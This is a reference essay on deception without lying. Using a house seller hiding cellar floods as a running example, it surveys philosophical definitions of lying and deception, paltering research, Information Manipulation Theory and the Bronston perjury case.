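# Deception without lying: withholding, obstructing and muddying the truth

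## Lying, deceiving, and keeping someone ignorant

Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. Deception is intentionally causing another person to acquire or keep a false belief, by any means. The two often overlap, but people disbelieve some lies, and people also deceive one another with true remarks, disguises and silence. People also leave others further from the truth than they need be by withholding information, avoiding it, talking without caring what is true, hindering those who look for the truth, and muddying the evidence. Philosophers have argued about the definition of lying since Augustine, who wrote two treatises on the subject. By the 1970s communication researchers were sorting deceptive messages into types, and courts have had to decide which of them amount to perjury.

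A house sale can illustrate the whole range. Suppose a woman knows that her cellar floods every winter. She can lie to a buyer and say that it never floods. She can say "it was dry all summer", which is true but will probably leave him believing that it never floods. She can say nothing. She can say whatever will sell the house, without caring whether it is true. She can keep the buyer's surveyor out of the cellar by losing the key on the morning of his visit. She can commission reports on the local groundwater that make the flood risk look like a matter of dispute among experts. If she has only seen a tide mark on the cellar wall and suspects what it means, she can avoid checking. In every case the buyer may pay too much for the house. Only the first case is plainly a lie, and it is much less clear how many of the others are deceptions.

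### What makes a statement a lie

James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). To lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending that the person believe it to be true. Philosophers have disputed all four conditions of this definition (a statement, a belief that it is false, an addressee, and an intention to deceive that addressee).

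On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, and a statement requires conventional signs. A nod or a message in Morse code can therefore be a lie, but a false limp or a wig cannot, and a seller who repaints a stained wall has stated nothing. Ordinary "lies of omission" are not lies on this definition either, because silence counts as a statement only when the parties already treat it as an answer. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

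Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner about the whereabouts of his comrade. He thinks the man is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, where the comrade turns out to be hiding. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Conversely, a seller who thinks her cellar is dry is not lying when she says so, even if it is wet. Philosophers disagree about whether the speaker must believe the statement is false. Thomas Carson, author of *Lying and Deception* (2010), thinks it is enough that she does not believe it or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people also lie when they assert something without qualification while neither believing nor disbelieving it. If Carson and Shiffrin are right, a seller who says whatever will make the sale, with no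 belief about whether it is true, is lying. On the traditional definition she is not, because her words don't contradict anything she believes.

The addressee condition excludes a trick that most people would find as shabby as lying. The buyer is listening in the hall and does not know that the seller and her husband are aware of him. They remark to each other how dry the cellar is. They are trying to deceive him, but they are not lying to him because they are not addressing him.

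A liar has to intend to deceive but doesn't have to succeed. A seller has still lied if the buyer laughs at the claim. But the traditional wording slightly misdescribes the intention, as one of Mahon's examples shows. A crime boss tells a henchman he suspects of informing that the organisation has no informants. He doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. Mahon's own definition therefore accepts either intention. Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, went further. He argued that the standard definition fails even for lies told in order to deceive, and he suggested two replacements.

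Others define lying much more broadly. Sissela Bok counts any intentionally deceptive statement as a lie, which would include "it was dry all summer", and the psychologist Paul Ekman includes deliberately withholding information. Mahon points out that Ekman's usage makes lying the same thing as intentional deceiving. We would then need a new word for the narrower act, without having made anything clearer.

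### Bald-faced lies

The hard case for the intention condition is the bald-faced lie, whose falsehood is obvious to both speaker and hearer. Carson gives two well-known examples. A student tells the dean that he did not cheat; both know that he did, but the dean punishes only students who admit it. A witness who saw the defendant commit a murder testifies that he did not, because the defendant would kill him for telling the truth, but he does not want anyone to believe him. In the house sale, suppose the seller knows that the buyer has seen the neighbour's photographs of the flooded cellar, but still writes "no history of flooding" on the sale questionnaire because she wants a clean form on file. It is hard to call this anything but a lie, yet she does not intend the buyer to believe it.

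Carson responded by replacing the intention to deceive with a warrant. On his account, a liar makes a statement that she believes to be false, or probably false, in a context in which she guarantees its truth, explicitly or by implication. Jennifer Saul instead requires that the speaker believe she is in such a context. Roy Sorensen holds that to lie is to assert what one does not believe. Andreas Stokke holds that to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, the stock of propositions that the parties accept for the purposes of their conversation. On this view, the student lies because he proposes that he and the dean proceed as if he had not cheated.

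None of these definitions is secure. In a review of Carson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon pointed out that Carson also describes warranting as an invitation to believe. If so, the frightened witness invites the jury to believe him without intending that they do, and it is difficult to say what such an invitation amounts to. Mahon discusses a further problem, with Carson's treatment of bargaining, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to Carson, two cynical negotiators who both expect false statements about their final price do not warrant those statements and so do not lie. But the student and the witness also speak to people who already know the truth, so it seems that they warrant nothing either, and the definition excludes the cases that made it appealing. Stokke's definition has a similar difficulty. Two party guests can talk about "the man drinking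 a martini" while both know that the glass holds something else. If adding a proposition to the common ground requires only that sort of pretence, it looks too weak to be assertion. If it requires more, the bald-faced liar is probably not proposing to do it.

In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan keep deception in the definition of lying by building it into assertion itself. On their account, a speaker asserts something only if she states it in conditions which, she believes, justify her hearer in thinking that she accepts it and that she means to contribute to his thinking so. A lie is an assertion of something the speaker believes false or not true. It differs from other deception because it is a breach of faith, in which the liar gets the victim to rely on her and then betrays that reliance. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*,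 illustrates this with the British minister John Profumo, who told the House of Commons in March 1963 that there had been no impropriety in his acquaintance with Christine Keeler. He had had an affair with her, and he expected the House to think him truthful.

This account has a serious problem because it excludes some apparent lies. Kant imagined a thief who seizes a man by the throat and demands to know where his money is. On Chisholm and Feehan's definition, the victim who answers "I have no money" has not lied, because he does not think the thief has good grounds to trust him. The same is true of someone who misdirects a murderer at the door. Carson objected that, on this definition, a notoriously dishonest person could never lie to people he knows distrust him, which seems wrong.

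The talk *Lying and Deception: A Happy Marriage* defends the tradition, arguing that philosophers made a mistake in moving away from the intent to deceive, partly because they can no longer explain some of the moral features of lying. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that any reasonable definition counts a statement as a lie if it is false, the speaker believes it is false, she intends to deceive by it, and she gives some assurance that it is true. "The cellar never floods", said to an unsuspecting buyer, meets all four conditions, so in the house sale the dispute affects only the questionnaire.

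### Deception needs neither a statement nor a falsehood

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike "lie", "deceive" is a success verb. If a buyer sees through a seller's lie, the seller has not deceived them.

The definition doesn't require a statement, and people can deceive in many ways without making one. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday, in order to catch a thief. Other people wear a wedding ring when they aren't married, or a police uniform when they aren't in the police. The definition doesn't require falsehood either. In an old joke, Trofim asks Pavel where his train is taking him, and Pavel says "to Pinsk". Trofim calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, when he is really going to Pinsk. Pavel's answer was true, but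 it would have deceived Trofim if he hadn't seen through it. The seller's remark about the summer misleads without a double bluff, by suggesting more than it states, which researchers call paltering.

A house buyer who already believes the cellar is dry acquires no new belief from the seller, but if she paints over the tide mark that would have corrected him, she has surely deceived him. Carson and many others therefore add "or persist in believing" to the definition of deception. Another amendment concerns the deceiver's own beliefs. In an example that Mahon takes from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is in fact dangerous. One of Carson's definitions counts this as deception, because Michael intentionally gave Gertrude a false belief that he did not share. A seller who says whatever will sell the house, with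 no opinion about whether it is true, is in the same position.

Mahon held in 2007 that a deceiver must work through evidence. On his view, giving someone a drug or an electric shock that makes him believe there are vampires in England does not deceive him, but persuading him with a book does. After reading Carson's argument to the contrary, Mahon granted in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece that operating on a sleeping person's brain should at least be a candidate for deception. Some philosophers also allow that a person can deceive by mistake, while Carson and others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not.

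### Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds

Chisholm and Feehan defined deception more broadly than anyone else. They held that a person can deceive by causing, or merely allowing, any of four outcomes: someone gains a false belief, keeps a false belief, loses a true belief, or fails to gain a true belief. This gives eight kinds of deception. The examples below apply their scheme to the house sale.

| What happens to the buyer's belief | By commission: the seller brings it about | By omission: the seller lets it happen |
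|---|---|---|
| He acquires a false belief | She tells him that the cellar never floods. | Her agent tells him so, and she stands by. |
| He keeps a false belief | He already thinks the cellar dry, and she paints over the tide mark that would have changed his mind. | He mentions that he takes the cellar to be dry, and she does not correct him. |
| He loses a true belief | A neighbour has told him about the floods, and she distracts him until he forgets. | The neighbour's remark slips his mind, and she does not remind him. |
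| He goes on lacking a true belief | She takes the insurer's letter about the floods out of the file before he reads it. | He never thinks about the cellar, and she does not bring it up. |

The upper two rows show what Chisholm and Feehan called positive deception, and the lower two show negative deception. Mahon's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are more innocent. In one, a person hides a section of the newspaper so that someone else will not read about a distant earthquake that hurt nobody. In another, a parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus.

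The scheme is valuable because it makes us ask what changed in the hearer's mind, but it counts far too much as deception. Chisholm and Feehan did not require the deceiver to intend anything, so on a literal reading we deceive people whenever we let them go on without a true belief, which we all do to nearly everyone about nearly everything.

The omissions are also difficult because it is not obvious when a failure to act causes a belief. In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) defined deception by commission and by omission in a modal logic of action and belief (roughly, a formal language for what agents bring about and what they believe). They concluded that deception involves inherently nonmonotonic reasoning about causes, meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion that was correct to draw before. In the house sale, for example, the seller's silence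 might look like the cause of the buyer's mistake until we learn that the buyer distrusted her from the start and would have ignored anything she told him.

### Is causing ignorance a way of deceiving?

Mahon objects that nobody in the lower half of the table has acquired or kept a false belief. A person who is prevented from learning something is ignorant, not mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. Mahon also cites the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. This makes the clients ignorant but does not deceive them. Even Chisholm and Feehan conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not use the word "deception" for hiding the truth.

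One reply is that ignorance about one matter tends to cause error about another. A buyer who has heard nothing about the cellar will usually believe, falsely, that the house has no serious fault or that its price reflects its condition. Many cases at the bottom of the table would then move to the top. Mahon could accept this, because it shows that withholding often leads to deception but doesn't affect his claim about the remaining cases.

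A defender of Chisholm and Feehan might instead appeal to Jennifer Lackey's distinction between deceiving someone and being *deceptive* to him. She counts hiding evidence or keeping it secret as being deceptive, whether or not it leads to a false belief. The seller who empties the file seems to be deceptive in this sense. But this is a second concept, and it does not show that deceiving is wider than Mahon thought.

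Carson argues that deception usually harms its victims because people cannot pursue their ends effectively when they act on false beliefs. Lacking true beliefs can have the same effect, and a buyer loses as much through ignorance as through being misled. This is a good argument against treating "I only kept him in the dark" as an excuse. But it does not show that keeping someone ignorant is the same act as deceiving him, since theft and arson are different crimes even when they cause equal losses.

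Mahon therefore seems right about the word, and the distinction is also useful in practice. A person in error has no reason to ask, because he thinks he already has the answer. An ignorant person who notices that he is missing information can ask, consult a surveyor, or walk away from the sale. Keeping him ignorant therefore often takes continued effort to conceal or obstruct, which a successful lie makes unnecessary.

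### Carson's map

Carson, like Mahon, distinguishes deceiving people from keeping them ignorant. His main categories are lying, deception and withholding information, which partly overlap. Most lies are attempts to deceive, though the frightened witness's lie is not. Most deceptions involve no lie, and people can withhold information with or without wanting to deceive. Under this scheme, "it was dry all summer" is deception without a lie if it misleads the listener, and silence is withholding, which might or might not also be deception.

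Carson thinks expectation and duty can turn silence into deception. Suppose a tax adviser knows of a legitimate exemption that would save her client money and does not mention it. Because clients expect advisers to report such things, Carson says, she intentionally causes the client to believe that no further saving is possible. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Mahon agrees that the adviser deceives if she intentionally causes the false belief, but he objects that the expectation alone does not mean she had that intention, since she may have been lazy. The same objection applies to the seller. A rule that obliges her to disclose floods would make her silence a breach of duty and might make the buyer's mistake entirely predictable, but it would leave open whether she intended the mistake. *The morality of deception* is similarly cautious, accepting that silence can deceive in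 some contexts but maintaining that misleading people differs in principle from merely not revealing something to them.

### McCornack's Information Manipulation Theory

In the late 1980s, most deception researchers instructed their participants either to lie or to tell the truth. The communication scholar Steven McCornack, then a doctoral student, instead gave his participants situations that had led other students to lie and asked what they would say. He had planned to code the answers as true or false, but the typical answer was a mixture of the two, so his coding scheme was useless.

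The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate and to follow certain maxims. Hearers use these expectations to work out what a speaker conveys beyond her words, which Grice called implicature. McCornack's Information Manipulation Theory (1992) sorts deceptive messages by which of Grice's maxims they break. The following table lists the maxims as set out in Gunlogson's *De-Maxim-izing Quality*.

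| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | How the seller might covertly break it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing you believe false, nothing you lack adequate evidence for | "The cellar never floods." |
| Quantity | Be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so | She goes through the faults of the house and leaves out the cellar. |
| Relation | Be relevant | To a question about damp she replies with the story of the new roof. |
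| Manner | Be clear | "There can be some seasonal moisture ingress, as with any property of this age." |

The word "covertly" matters because a speaker can also break a maxim openly, without misleading anyone. Gilbert (2012), in *I Never Said That!*, gives the example "that class makes me sick". A student who says this as a complaint breaks the maxim of Quality openly and everyone understands, but a student who says it while feigning illness to avoid the class breaks the same maxim covertly and misleads. Early experiments by McCornack, Timothy Levine and their colleagues gave the scheme some support: people judged messages that broke any of the four maxims to be more deceptive than honest ones, and breaches of Quality to be the most deceptive. A later study in Hong Kong found that participants regarded only breaches of Quality and Relation as deceptive, so the four categories may not matter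 equally everywhere. To explain why some forms of message seem more deceptive than others, Gilbert asked 167 participants how responsible the speaker and hearer were for the hearer's understanding, but found little or no connection between their answers and the form of message.

Scott Jacobs, Edwin Dawson and Dale Brashers raised the main objection in 1996. They argued that breaking a maxim is not enough for deception, because deception requires a false belief, and unless the maxim is Quality, the hearer must infer that belief himself. If the seller leaves the cellar out of her list, the buyer is merely ignorant unless he infers that the list is complete. This is Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error in different terms. McCornack and his colleagues replied that their theory describes how deceivers put messages together, and that they had never claimed it covered the hearer's side.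 The reply is fair, but it reduces a covert breach to a technique for deceiving people and leaves open whether anyone has been deceived. McCornack later said that his framework was not really a theory, and in 2014 he and his colleagues replaced it with a more ambitious account of how speakers produce deceptive talk.

The first formal test of that account, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. Morrison and colleagues collected data at two institutions and found that people breached Quality more often than Manner, and Manner more often than Relation, within deceptive messages. People were also more likely to falsify a piece of information the more problematic it was in its context. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the strongest single influence on whether people deceive is the information they have in memory.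 This is plausible, and it also raises the question of how people came to have that information in memory, or to lack it, which neither Morrison and colleagues nor the philosophers were studying.

### Outside the conversation

Suppose a seller has seen the tide mark but never goes down to look. When the buyer asks about floods, she sincerely says that she does not know of any. None of the three classifications properly covers what she did, because she withheld no knowledge but avoided finding out more. Chisholm and Feehan's classification captures the effect on the buyer, who still lacks a true belief, but it groups her with a seller who never had any reason to look. Grice's rule against saying things for which one lacks adequate evidence comes closest. However, a careful "not that I know of" fully complies with it, because the rule applies only to claims and concerns whether she has the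 evidence, not whether she avoided getting it.

Information Manipulation Theory cannot describe interference with the surveyor, since a lost key is not a message. Chisholm and Feehan can describe it as preventing someone from acquiring a true belief, and Carson ends his map with two similar concepts, preventing people from acquiring true beliefs and undermining knowledge of and trust in reliable sources. But Chisholm and Feehan's scheme classifies acts by what happens in one person's mind, so taking a letter out of a file, locking out a surveyor and getting a hydrologist to withdraw his findings all count as the same. The three acts differ greatly in how many people they affect and in whether anyone could put the damage right by asking a better question.

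As the groundwater reports show, a buyer can also be left in doubt, which is neither error nor ignorance. A buyer in error believes that the cellar is dry. An ignorant buyer has no belief on the matter, perhaps because he has never thought about the cellar. A buyer in doubt has thought about it and looked at some evidence, but he cannot tell which way it points. Like the ignorant buyer, he has no settled belief about the floods, but he does believe that the evidence leaves the question open. If the evidence in fact settles the question, that belief is false. Someone who plants such doubt may therefore be a deceiver even by Mahon's strict standard. Mahon considers the reverse case, taken from Carson, in which someone solemnly asserts what he fully believes but hides serious reasons for doubting it, so that his audience will think the evidence stronger than it is. Mahon calls this attempted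 deception about the evidence. There seems to be no reason to treat making the evidence look weaker than it is any differently.

The last distinction concerns the agent's state of mind. She acts with intent if she aims to leave the buyer mistaken, ignorant or in doubt. She is indifferent if she does not care whether what she says is true so long as the house sells. She is negligent if she has no such aim but fails to take the care she owed. The same outward act can come from more than one of these states, so some cells in the following table have two entries.

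*The seller's options, in this reference's own arrangement (not taken from any of the authors above)*

| What the seller does | What she acts on | Result for the buyer | Her state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the cellar never floods | The hearer | Error | Intent |
| Says "it was dry all summer" | The hearer | Error | Intent |
| Says nothing | The hearer, by omission | Ignorance; error if he takes silence for good news | Intent, or negligence if she forgot |
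| Never checks | Her own inquiry | Ignorance, which he shares with her | Negligence, or intent if she is avoiding the answer |
| Says whatever sells | The hearer | Error, or a true belief by luck | Indifference |
| Keeps the surveyor out | Other people's inquiry | Ignorance | Intent |
| Commissions reports that make the risk look disputed | The shared evidence | Doubt, with an error about the state of the evidence | Intent |

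## Misleading people with true statements

A true statement misleads when the hearer has good reason to draw a false conclusion from it. Suppose the buyer asks whether the cellar gets wet and the seller answers "it was dry all summer". He assumes that she is following Grice's maxims and so is trying to help him. He asked about the whole year and she spoke only about the summer, so he looks for a reason why a helpful person would reply this way. A helpful person who knew about winter floods would have mentioned them, so he infers that she knows of none and, because she lives in the house, that there have been none. Each step is reasonable, and his only mistake is assuming that she is trying to help.

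This conclusion is an implicature, not part of what the sentence means. The seller could add "but it floods every winter" without contradicting herself. In a simpler case from López (2023), *The Whole Truth?*, Chris asks how an exam went and Sam answers that some students got an A. Chris will conclude that not all did, because someone who knew that all had would have said so. But Sam's answer is true even if every student got an A.

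*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) begins with a famous example. On January 21, 1998, the broadcaster Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton, using the present tense, denied any improper relationship. Lehrer then asked about the past: "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship – that is accurate." This was true because the relationship had ended months earlier, but a viewer who assumed that Clinton was answering Lehrer's question would think he was denying a past relationship as well.

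Clinton's last three words complicate the example. If "that" referred to his own sentence, he told the truth, but if it referred to Lehrer's, he confirmed something he knew to be false. Whether he lied therefore depends on what he said rather than what he implied, and philosophers disagree about how to separate the two.

### Where saying ends and implying begins

Jennifer Saul holds that context contributes to what a speaker says only where the sentence would otherwise be neither true nor false. "That looks tasty", for example, needs context to settle what "that" is. Context also settles which place and which summer "It was dry all summer" is about, but the sentence then needs nothing more from context to be true or false, so the seller has said nothing about the winter.

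Andreas Stokke thinks that Saul's account leaves out some lies. Van Elswyk describes his main example in *Deceiving without answering* (2019). A woman called Doris got drunk at an office party and insulted her boss, Sean, who took it lightly and stayed friends with her. She later lost her job in a round of general cutbacks. Elizabeth is thinking of hiring Doris and asks William, Doris's resentful ex-husband, why she lost her job. He answers, "Doris insulted Sean at a party." Stokke thinks William has lied, but that the same sentence would only have been misleading if Elizabeth had asked how Doris got on with Sean. Saul's account cannot distinguish these cases, because in both of them William's sentence is complete and he believes it.

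Stokke's alternative relies on the question under discussion, the question the participants are trying to answer, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud. According to Stokke, what a speaker says is the weakest answer to this question that either entails the literal content of her sentence or follows from it. The weakest answer is the one that claims least. When Elizabeth asks why Doris lost her job, the weakest answer that entails the insult is that she lost it because she insulted Sean at a party. William believes this is false, so on this account he lies.

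Stokke's rule seems too strong, because it counts the house seller and Clinton as liars, and both are standard examples of misleading without lying. The buyer's question, "has the cellar ever flooded?", has two possible answers: that it has and that it has not. If "dry" means "not flooded", then "it has never flooded" entails the seller's words, because a cellar that has never flooded did not flood this summer. On Stokke's rule, the seller therefore said that the cellar had never flooded, and she lied. Clinton also lied on this rule, whatever "that" referred to, because if there had never been a relationship, there was none in January 1998.

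Van Elswyk's first counterexample supports this suspicion. Suppose William answers, "Well, Doris did insult Sean at a party." The words "well" and "did" don't affect whether the sentence is true, but they signal that he is offering evidence rather than an answer. He could add that the insult wasn't why she lost her job without contradicting himself. If Elizabeth later accuses him of lying, he can credibly reply that he only told her about the party. Nobody would accept this defence after the blunt version. Stokke's rule gives both versions the same content, so it wrongly counts him as lying in both.

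Changes of subject cause a different problem. Norma asks Larry whether he knows a lot about logic, and he says "my book is about logic". Larry has written a book about cats, and his book club has assigned him a book about logic that he hasn't opened. No answer to Norma's question entails Larry's sentence, however "my book" is read. In such cases Stokke falls back on the broadest question, "what is the world like?", and concludes that Larry said only that he has some relation to a book about logic. Van Elswyk objects that nobody would take Larry to be saying this, because everybody already knows that he has some such relation, such as being heavier than the book.

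Van Elswyk then alters the case so that every book Larry could mean is about cats. Larry now disbelieves everything his sentence could reasonably mean, so he is surely lying, but on Stokke's account he has told the truth because he is still heavier than a logic book. Saul's account handles this case better, because she holds that a speaker who uses such a sentence lies if they disbelieve every available reading, and merely misleads if they can fall back on one they believe.

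Van Elswyk concludes that no existing account of what is said fits all the cases. Saul's fails on William's blunt answer, and Stokke's fails on the hesitant answer and the altered Larry. Van Elswyk is sympathetic to the idea that the surrounding conversation affects what a speaker says. But we need to know when it does or, if it always does, we need a finer description of how replies relate to questions. Linguists have proposed anywhere from four such relations to more than a hundred. For now, it is probably most useful to ask whether a speaker who has been caught out could credibly claim that she meant only what her words literally mean.

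It can also be unclear which question is under discussion. Levc (2024), in *Deception, the Lying-Misleading Distinction, and Strategic Subject-Change*, describes speakers who change the subject to avoid a topic and make this aim hard to detect. In one of his examples, Carina asks Peggy to move in with her. Peggy doesn't feel ready, but says she is short of money and may not be able to afford it. Carina might have wanted a yes or no, or only Peggy's thoughts on the idea, and Levc suggests that Carina herself may be unsure which. This is awkward for Stokke, because we cannot use his theory to work out what a speaker said when the participants cannot tell which question is under discussion.

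Peggy probably misleads Carina, who will think that money is the obstacle, but changing the subject need not mislead anyone about the original topic. In another of Levc's examples, Nelly asks Clark about his job. Clark has just been fired, so he turns to a friend and asks about the friend's new dog. Nelly learns nothing about his job, but she has no particular reason to form a false belief about it. When an MP asked Boris Johnson what had gone on in his flat on the date of an alleged lockdown party, he praised the vaccine programme. His critics objected, and the argument turned to whether he had answered. Levc counts this as a success for Johnson, who had neither admitted nor denied the party.

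### Paltering in negotiations

Rogers and colleagues define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In one of their examples, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, but tells that candidate that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, but they make the candidate think she has serious rivals. If the candidate had instead said "you must have many other qualified candidates" and the recruiter had let it pass, Rogers and colleagues would call the recruiter's silence a lie by omission, though in this report's terms it is withholding.

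A pilot study tested whether ordinary people can distinguish paltering from lying and misleading by omission. After reading definitions of all three, 100 online participants sorted nine examples. They got 7.9 right on average and were as accurate about paltering as about the other categories. In a second pilot study, 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School reported their own habits. 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, 57% said they misled by omission that often, and 21% said they lied that often. When they paltered, 32% thought they were being honest, compared with 5% when they lied.

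The figures from the managers need some caution, both because the managers were reporting their own deceptions and because Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Artful Paltering*, reportedly helped collect the data. In 2023, on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers she had co-authored, which have since been retracted. Gino sued them. The project Many Co-Authors asked her co-authors where their data came from and published the answers without vetting them. In its *Living #49*, three of her co-authors on the paltering paper report that she took part in collecting data for the study of managers but not for the paper's other studies, while Zeckhauser says he does not know. Rogers has posted the data from the managers online.

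In their first main experiment, Rogers and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to palter than to lie. They asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year, and being asked by a buyer whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or lie. The others could tell the truth or palter, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the previous week in freezing weather. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering a 60% chance and lying an 80% chance. Although paltering was less likely to earn the bonus than lying, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Rogers and colleagues conclude that people prefer paltering to lying, which is plausible, but no participant had to choose between the two.

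In the second experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a property and negotiated face to face with a trained assistant playing the buyer. The buyer secretly planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying "we have only ever developed residential property before". Afterwards, the seller learned the buyer's real plan.

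| What the buyer did | Lowest price sellers would accept (average) | Sellers who expected commercial use | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) | Change in willingness to negotiate with the buyer again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 5.99 | −0.26 |
| Paltered | $46.5 million | 8% | 2.98 | −2.11 |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.32 | −2.12 |

Paltering worked about as well as lying, and it damaged the buyer's reputation about as badly once the seller found out. Sellers rated palterers as slightly more honest than liars, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 80 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest real difference, so it does not show that targets see no difference. In the third experiment, 155 online participants read about a similar negotiation. They rated the palter 4.30 out of 7 for unethicality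 and the lie 4.61, again with no significant difference, and said they would be equally reluctant to negotiate with either buyer again.

Two further experiments compared how palterers and their targets judged the same act. In the first, 258 online participants imagined either selling a car with a palter or buying one and then discovering the truth. Even the sellers did not think they had behaved well, rating their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, and buyers rated the seller at 2.49. Rogers and colleagues had participants imagine that they had paltered even if they had initially preferred the truthful reply, which may have lowered the sellers' average.

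The other comparison used 98 pairs who negotiated over a property by online chat. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their sellers, on learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues describe this as a broken mental model, in which palterers fail to see how their targets will judge them. But buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their sellers did, at 6.1 against 4.6. The gap was wider for paltering, but only by a marginally significant amount. Only about half of the buyers told to be honest actually were, and a fifth of them paltered, so the comparison does not cleanly separate paltering from honesty.

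This experiment also casts doubt on whether paltering is profitable. Among pairs who agreed a price, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more than those told to be honest. But 15% of the paltering group's negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% of the honest group's, and the advantage disappears when the failed negotiations are included.

In the final experiment, 255 online participants played a car seller who had paltered about the engine. They judged themselves more harshly if the buyer had asked about the engine (2.74 out of 7) than if they had volunteered the misleading remark (3.41). This suggests that speakers find it harder to excuse their own paltering when it answers a direct question. Every participant played the seller, although Rogers and colleagues present the result partly as a finding about how targets judge palterers. The experiments don't show how often palterers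 get caught in ordinary life, because the researchers always revealed the truth to the targets.

### When it is safer to be uninformative

A speaker who misleads with the truth must reveal some of it. A suspicious buyer who hears "It was dry all summer" may realize he should ask about the winter. He learns nothing from "Have you seen the garden?", though such an obvious evasion might itself make him suspicious. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) examines how people handle this trade-off.

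In a preliminary study, 96 psychology students chose how to respond in seven situations that gave them a motive to deceive. In one, a man has lost heavily at blackjack in Las Vegas, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth such as "I won $2000 playing Poker" 37% of the time, an uninformative remark 15% of the time and a lie 10% of the time.

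Ransom and colleagues then designed a game in which a pirate has to keep an explorer from finding treasure. Both players see four maps, only one of which is genuine. The pirate must reveal a few places where treasure really is buried, so he cannot lie. A misleading hint makes a false map look right, but it may also rule out one or two of the other maps. An uninformative hint fits all four maps equally well. In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate over 30 rounds. The more maps the misleading hint ruled out, the less often they chose it. Ransom and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers in the pirate's crew to make the explorer seem more or less suspicious, but this had no detectable effect.

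They suspected that the crew was too indirect a cue, so in a second experiment they told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. Among the 76 participants they analysed, those facing a trusting explorer were much more likely to mislead, while those facing a suspicious one more often gave an uninformative hint.

Ransom and colleagues also sketched a mathematical model of these choices. Let P(*h* | *x*) be the probability that the receiver assigns to the true hypothesis *h* after seeing hint *x*. The sender chooses *x* with a probability proportional to P(*h* | *x*)^α. If α is positive, the sender favours hints that lead the receiver towards the truth. If it is negative, he favours hints that lead her away from it, and if it is zero, he chooses at random. The receiver doesn't know which kind of sender she faces, so she has to weigh the possibilities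 when she interprets the hint. The seller's remark about the summer misleads a buyer who is confident that the seller means to help, but a buyer who suspects otherwise may work out from it where to look.

Participants in both experiments chose uninformative hints most often, although the students in the preliminary study had preferred to mislead. Ransom and colleagues suggest that ruling out even one map in four gives a lot away. The rules of the game may also matter, because the explorer cannot ask a second question. In a conversation, the main disadvantage of an evasive answer is that the other person may notice it and keep asking.

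### Bronston v. United States

*Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court's most influential decision on perjury, concerned a true but misleading answer. During bankruptcy proceedings, a lawyer asked the businessman Samuel Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. Bronston said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had, and he answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Switzerland. The people in the courtroom took him to mean that he had never had one.

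A jury found that Bronston had intended to mislead, and the Court of Appeals upheld his conviction, calling his answer "a lie by negative implication". The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he does not believe but does not extend to what a true statement implies. The Court said that if an answer doesn't address the question, the lawyer must ask again. It also did not want juries to guess whether a true answer was meant to mislead, because witnesses might then fear punishment for a questioner's misunderstandings. Bronston would not be a liar by Saul's definition, or by Stokke's, because whether he had a personal bank account neither entails nor follows from the fact that his company had one.

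The rule depends on questioners noticing when their question hasn't been answered, and the experiments by Rogers and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will. Sellers in the face-to-face negotiation asked directly about commercial development and heard only about the buyer's past projects. Only 8% of these sellers expected commercial use afterwards, and as a group they trusted the buyer no less than sellers who had heard the truth did. However, the sellers were students, and a trained lawyer ought to do better.

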